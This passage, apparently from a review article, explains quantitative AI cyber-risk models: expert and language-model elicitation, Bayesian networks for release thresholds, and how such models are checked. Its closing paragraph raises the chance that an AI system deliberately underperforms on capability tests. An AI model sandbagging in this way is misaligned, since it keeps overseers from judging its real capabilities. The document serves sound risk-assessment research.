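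Experts answer questions such as "If this task is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to succeed at this step?" They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and revise them. One risk model takes experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also used a language model to simulate the experts.

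| Part of the method | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Scenarios and steps | The researchers, with checks by cybersecurity experts |
| Numbers without AI | The researchers, from past attacks and statistics, with a full review by at least one expert |
| Order of the test tasks by difficulty | A language model, with a check against experts' rankings |
| Effect of AI on each number | Human experts or, in the simulated version, a language model playing five cybersecurity experts |

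Because of this mixture, it matters which version produced a published number. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. In another comparison, which covered a whole risk model, the language model's estimates were considerably more pessimistic about how useful AI would be to attackers once it could solve all the hacking exercises in Cybench. When the researchers switched to a similar benchmark, the language model's estimates of AI's effect changed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which is evidence that the estimates are repeatable but not that they are accurate.

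They also tested a human reviewer. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, with made-up reasons, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The expert was evidently paying attention and could spot a bad number, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right.

### Which numbers matter most

The formula already limits which numbers AI can change most. Suppose 20 groups each make five attacks a year, an attack has three steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and a success costs the victim $2 million. Nine of the 100 attacks succeed, which costs $18 million. Perfect AI help could do this much:

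| Number | Without AI | Highest possible | Most that damage could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest step | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| Middle step | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| Hardest step | 0.2 | 1 | 5 times |
| Attacks per group | 5 a year | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Murray and colleagues save time by not estimating AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because improving any one of these steps could raise the damage by less than a fifth. They expect that it may at first be better to focus more careful estimates on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attacks.

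The hardest step is also a good place for a defence. Lowering a step's success rate by ten percentage points halves the damage if the step is the hardest, but removes only a ninth if it is the easiest. Murray and colleagues call the hardest steps bottlenecks and hope to use them to direct defensive spending. They contrast this with the approach of Rodriguez and colleagues, who identify bottlenecks by the resources they take. Using more than 12,000 cases of AI use in real cyber attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed. The two methods could easily pick different steps, since a step that takes few resources can fail often and one that takes many can be almost certain to work.

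Murray and colleagues left out several connections to keep the models manageable. For example, more groups would probably attack if AI made success more likely, but the models have no arrow for this. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 10 groups attack once each with a 2% chance of success, for an average of 0.2 successes. If it helps a lot, 30 groups attack once each with a 10% chance, for an average of 3. The average across the two cases is 1.6 successes. A model without the arrow would multiply the average number of groups, 20, by the average chance of success, 6%, and get 1.2, so the correct figure is a third higher.

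Murray and colleagues also set to zero the chance of success by a route that isn't in the model, though they say they don't claim to have found every route. The same simplification in the example network would remove the 0.05 chance of an accident without undetected flaws, and the overall chance of an accident would fall from 0.13 to 0.09.

Adding detail might not help. Murray and colleagues note that narrower steps are easier to match to a benchmark, but experts may each imagine a different way of carrying them out. The combined answer could then describe an attack none of them had in mind. The researchers therefore stop splitting a step when there are good records of how often it succeeds as a whole.

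Their review of earlier work on AI risk covers fault trees, scenario planning, safety arguments and a proposal for qualitative causal mapping, but mentions no fuzzy cognitive map or MICMAC study. Because the review didn't survey those two methods specifically, a study that used them on catastrophic AI risk with a real panel may exist. The fuzzy map that language models drew from Kissinger's essay did not involve a panel.

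### From a network to a threshold

AI companies have published thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Jackson and colleagues found that these thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. They propose instead using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a defined threshold, and updating it as evidence comes in.

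Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their worked example. One factor is the rise in phishing that AI makes possible, which has four possible levels and might depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well current filters work. Other factors cover how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, and how much of the work they automate. Jackson and colleagues chose these factors from published studies, crime statistics and company reports. They are proposing how to build such networks, and they present the phishing factors as illustrations.

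One suggestion is to give an expert's estimate the weight of a certain number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, and the analyst treats that as ten cases, of which three succeeded. If four of the next 40 real attacks succeed, the combined estimate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. Phishing is common enough that real cases would soon outweigh the expert's opinion, but there are no real cases of a catastrophe, so that estimate would stay at whatever the expert first said.

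Even plentiful data need careful interpretation. Jackson and colleagues report that an industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. AI improved greatly over those years, but much else changed too, so the increase can't be used as the strength of a causal map's arrow from AI to phishing. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and recommend combining many sources.

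They expect such a network to show which defence would reduce risk the most, partly by varying the probabilities of factors that have no causes in the map. For those factors, such as public oversight in the example network, observing a value and setting it give the same answer inside the network. The answers can differ for factors that do have causes in the map, such as the volume of phishing. Entering a high volume as an observation would also raise the network's estimate of how good attackers' tools are, while setting the volume would not.

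### Checking the models against events

Jackson and colleagues recommend several tests for a finished network, because nobody has records of the intolerable harm it is supposed to predict. Some tests compare the network with existing theories or ask experts whether it looks right, so they mainly measure agreement. The strictest test is to give the network only what people knew before a real incident and see whether it predicts what followed. One candidate incident is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

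Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. One of their models already predicts that, once AI solves nearly all of BountyBench, another test of hacking ability, the number of attacks per group will rise substantially for extortion that involves both locking and stealing data. Outsiders could check this prediction, and Murray and colleagues think companies that track cyber attacks would notice a rise of that size. But its cause would be hard to establish, because AI's abilities and attackers' behaviour are changing at the same time, and attackers can use freely downloadable models as well as the best commercial ones.

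The method also needs benchmarks that the best models can't yet solve, and Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Once models solve every task in a benchmark, the experts' answers don't cover more capable models, so any estimate for those models is an extrapolation.

Murray and colleagues believe their method will also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. Loss of control is the hardest case because there is no baseline record of the same harm occurring before AI was involved. Their scenarios look about 12 months ahead and lean towards attacks that have happened before. Their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the ranges probably understate the total risk if rare, enormous losses make up much of it.

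They expect one missing factor, the chance that tests understate what an AI can do, to outweigh all the others once somebody adds it. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the system may have deliberately performed badly. Either would make every benchmark-based estimate too low across all the scenarios. The current models assume that the tests are accurate.
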